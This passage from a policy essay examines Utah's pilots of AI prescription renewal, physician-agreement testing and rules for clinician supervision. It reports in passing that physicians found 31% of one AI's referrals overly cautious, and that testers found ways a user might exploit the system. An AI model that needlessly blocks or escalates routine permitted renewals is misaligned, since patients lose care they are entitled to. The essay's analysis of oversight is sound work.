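Passing the first stage proves less than it seems to. Four disagreements in 250 is a rate of 1.6%, but a system with a higher true rate could pass by luck. The highest true rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which four or fewer disagreements would occur only 5% of the time:

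*Σ C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, adding the terms for k = 0 to 4*

The answer is about 3.6%, or one disagreement in 28. The second stage allows up to nine disagreements in 1,000, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1.6%.

Serious errors are harder to rule out because they are rarer. If physicians find none in all 1,250 cases, the equation is simpler:

*(1 − p)¹²⁵⁰ = 0.05*

This gives 0.24%, or about 1 in 400. Constantin reports that Legion has treated nearly 10,000 patients in Texas. If a service with 10,000 patients renewed each prescription every 90 days, it would handle about 40,000 renewals a year and, at that rate, make 100 serious errors. A 10% monthly sample would contain fewer than one of these errors on average, and none in more than 40% of months. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, physicians would have to check about 30,000 cases without finding a serious error.

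These calculations also assume that physicians notice every serious error, which only a test with planted errors could check. And an agreement rate weights all disagreements equally, so four disputes over a missing blood pressure reading would use up Legion's allowance, but one missed case of mania would not.

### The dispute over Doctronic

Doctronic's pilot started with a looser test. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, names several benchmarks, including the rate of agreement with physicians, but sets no pass marks. Physicians were to approve renewals for the first 250 patients, check each renewal for the next 1,000 after it was issued, and then review 5–10% of renewals each month.

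The state later changed the first stage so that each group of medications now needs 250 renewals of its own before it can advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office must still approve the move. This is an improvement, because 250 blood pressure renewals provide little evidence about antidepressant renewals. But the agreement's drug list puts antidepressants in the same class as drugs for migraine, dementia and restless legs. If the state uses those classes as its groups, an antidepressant such as sertraline could advance based partly on renewals of migraine drugs.

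Eleven of the state medical board's 14 members signed the April letter asking for a suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) quotes the chair, Alan Smith, who feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths". Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told the board that physicians could not opt out of the program because the choice belonged to the patient. A psychiatrist who uses renewals as a reason to see a patient could therefore lose that opportunity.

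The state replied the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal, and that the AI office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also reminded the board that the board's role was advisory. Their reply was a fair defense of the first phase, but it did little to address the board's worry about what would happen once physicians stopped approving each renewal.

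In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The office has since set up a working group with the board, which now sees new proposals before the state approves them.

### Results so far

About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. According to its web page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found ways that a determined user might exploit the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

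The five-month results included the 91% agreement rate on recommended renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that either the first or a second physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. The second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had wanted more information, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review.

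*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another. This is encouraging for Doctronic but raises a problem for Legion's test. If two careful physicians agree on only 91% of renewals, even an AI as good as a physician would almost never reach 98%. Even under the more generous count of disagreements that produced 97%, such an AI would have only about a 13% chance of passing the first stage. Since lenient reviewers also make the test easier to pass, Utah should define what counts as a disagreement before Legion starts and have physicians outside the company settle disputes.

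The AI may also change after it passes the test. Physicians considered 31% of the referrals from Doctronic's AI overly cautious, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more, though the state was in no hurry for that. Michelle Mello has warned of "scope creep", TechTarget reports, in which a company makes significant changes to a tool after the close scrutiny has ended. A retuned system should have to repeat at least part of the test.

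Even the size of the second phase is unclear. Fierce Healthcare describes it as a check of 10% of cases, while the signed agreement requires physicians to review all 1,000. If physicians checked only 100 cases and found no serious errors, they could rule out a serious error rate above about 1 in 34. If they checked all 1,000 and found none, they could rule out a rate above about 1 in 334.

### Who answers for a renewal

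Patients injured in any of Utah's pilots keep their right to sue. The Utah Department of Commerce states that Legion's agreement waives no liability or legal remedies, and Doctronic's agreement has similar terms. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* that Doctronic also bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

Doctronic's terms of use stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office proposed removing the clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. In its FAQ, the office now tells patients that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must insure against AI errors or cover the cost themselves.

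In its agreement with Doctronic, Utah promises not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a clinician who relies on the AI, solely for being the named prescriber, as long as the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. The FAQ nonetheless describes the licensing standards for supervising clinicians as "untouched". Physicians can still be sued for malpractice, but Utah has in effect removed the threat of discipline for putting their names on renewals that may have gone unread. This protects them from blame for a system they don't control, but it also gives them less reason to object when the company allows them too little time.

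### Access and the later pilots

In its policy memorandum, the office also considered whether the AI should have to see a patient's medical record before each renewal. A record might show that a patient on an antidepressant has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. But 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement could exclude many of them. The office argued that pharmacists, telehealth companies and busy clinics already renew prescriptions with limited information. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and document the reasons patients give for declining.

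This is a reasonable compromise for allergy pills but less convincing for psychiatric drugs, because the AI would have to rely on what the patient reports. Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, raises that problem in Fox News' *AI chatbots refilling psych meds sparks debate*. He also doubts that Legion's pilot will improve access much, since patients must already be stable and in care to qualify.

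Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that Utah approved in October 2026. August AI renews existing prescriptions and screens for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness drafts pelvic floor exercise plans for physical therapists to review. Nolla Health diagnoses and treats acne, which is unrelated to mental health, but its agreement has the best-designed test of the three. Two physicians must review every prescription in the first phase. To advance, the AI needs at least 95% agreement and must not miss any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out treatment.

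A perfect record on hard stops shows little if few patients had one. If 20 patients had one and the AI caught all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Legion could apply the same test to suicidal thinking and mania, but it would need simulated patients to get enough cases.

After a severe adverse event, Nolla and Expect Fitness must also report to the state within 24 hours and immediately return to full human review. A company that had been checking 10% of its cases would then need ten times as many review hours, so it must either keep extra clinicians available or stop accepting patients until it finds them.

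### A sample rule

No single option above is enough. A ratio doesn't guarantee that anyone is on duty at night, a response-time standard ignores conversations without flags, and phased review can end with almost nobody reading. A legislature could combine them in a rule for any operator that must have clinical supervision by law or that advertises it:

1. **Floor.** The operator provides at least 2 minutes of clinician review time per active user per week. An active user is anyone who has sent a message in the past seven days.
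2. **Risk.** The minimum rises to 15 minutes for users who have reported suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or left a psychiatric hospital, in the past 90 days. It also applies to anyone whom the operator hasn't screened in that time.
3. **Response.** Whenever the tool is open, a clinician reads and acts on 95% of urgent flags within 15 minutes and on all of them within an hour.
4. **Reading.** Clinicians read a random 10% of unflagged conversations, up to 400 a week. Nobody's review time counts beyond five hours a day.
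5. **Changes.** After a major change to the AI or its flag threshold, clinicians read a larger sample until the regulator approves a return to the usual one.
6. **Authority.** Any supervising clinician on duty can close the tool to new conversations without risking their job.
7. **Reporting.** Every quarter, a named executive signs a public report on users, review hours, waiting times, threshold changes and the share of planted errors that clinicians caught.
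8. **Penalties.** An operator that falls short pays twice the wages it saved and can't accept new users until it has met the rule for four weeks. A licensing board can't discipline a clinician for a shortage that they reported, unless they falsified a record.

The 2-minute figure comes from the staffing example, and the 15-minute figure from the typical therapist time in guided internet therapy. No evidence supports either as a safety threshold, so the regulator should revise both once the quarterly reports show how waiting times and missed errors vary with staffing.

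Suppose 3% of the example's 10,000 users are in the higher-risk group. The floor is then 398 hours a week, or about 16 clinicians with 25 review hours each, which is roughly one clinician per 630 users. At $90 an hour, this costs $186 per user per year. The floor also exceeds the 336 hours a week needed to keep two clinicians on duty day and night. If 10% of users are at higher risk, the floor rises to 550 hours, or 22 clinicians.

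### How an operator might get around it

An operator could evade the rule most easily by not screening users for risk. Treating the 300 higher-risk users as ordinary ones would save it 65 clinician hours a week, worth about $300,000 a year. The rule therefore counts unscreened users at the higher rate. An operator could still word its screening questions so gently that few people answer yes, so the regulator should require a standard questionnaire.

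Raising the flag threshold would shorten reported waiting times, even if more conversations that needed a response went unflagged. Clinicians should eventually find some of these conversations in the random sample. A weekly sample of 400 is too small to reveal a few missed crises, but the samples add up to more than 5,000 conversations over a quarter. The regulator could also send test conversations through the tool and see which ones it flags.

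Padding the hours is harder to prevent. A clinician can leave a transcript open during lunch, and a manager can record a meeting as review. Planted errors help detect padding, since a team that reports 400 hours of review a week but misses half of the planted crises either isn't reading the transcripts or can't recognize a crisis.

Fixed fines would not deter a large operator. If it employed 10 clinicians instead of 16, it would save about $13,000 a week. California fines a hospital $15,000 for a first violation of its nurse ratios, and a single fine of that size would be little more than a week's savings. Under the sample rule, the operator would pay nearly $27,000 for each week of the shortage.

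The rule has one gap that rewording cannot close. Where the law allows a chatbot to operate without a clinician, an operator could stop claiming supervision and dismiss its reviewers. Some patients would then lose supervision that was imperfect but better than none. A state could prevent this by requiring supervision for every tool that treats a diagnosed condition, but some tools would then leave the market.

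### Small providers

If a clinic offers a chatbot to 200 patients, none of them at higher risk, the floor is less than 7 hours of supervision a week. That time would cost about $600, and one psychologist could fit it around other work. At the example's rates, the clinic would get about 13 flags a week.

The response standard is the difficult part. Keeping a clinician on duty all week would cost about $15,000, or $76 per patient, so a fixed ratio of one clinician on duty at all times would force the clinic to close the service. The sample rule gives the clinic other choices, because it applies only when the tool is open and doesn't require the clinician to sit at a screen. The clinic could also share a team with nine similar clinics. The ten clinics would have about 130 flags a week, which would keep one clinician busy less than a fifth of the time, and flags would wait about four minutes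 on average. The cost would fall to about $7.60 per patient per week, still far more than a large operator pays.

Exempting small clinics would be simpler, but a large company could then divide itself into subsidiaries with 200 users each, and a patient in a small clinic is in just as much danger when nobody reads the flag. If a legislature still wants an exemption, it should limit it to night cover and count all users of the same chatbot under common ownership together.
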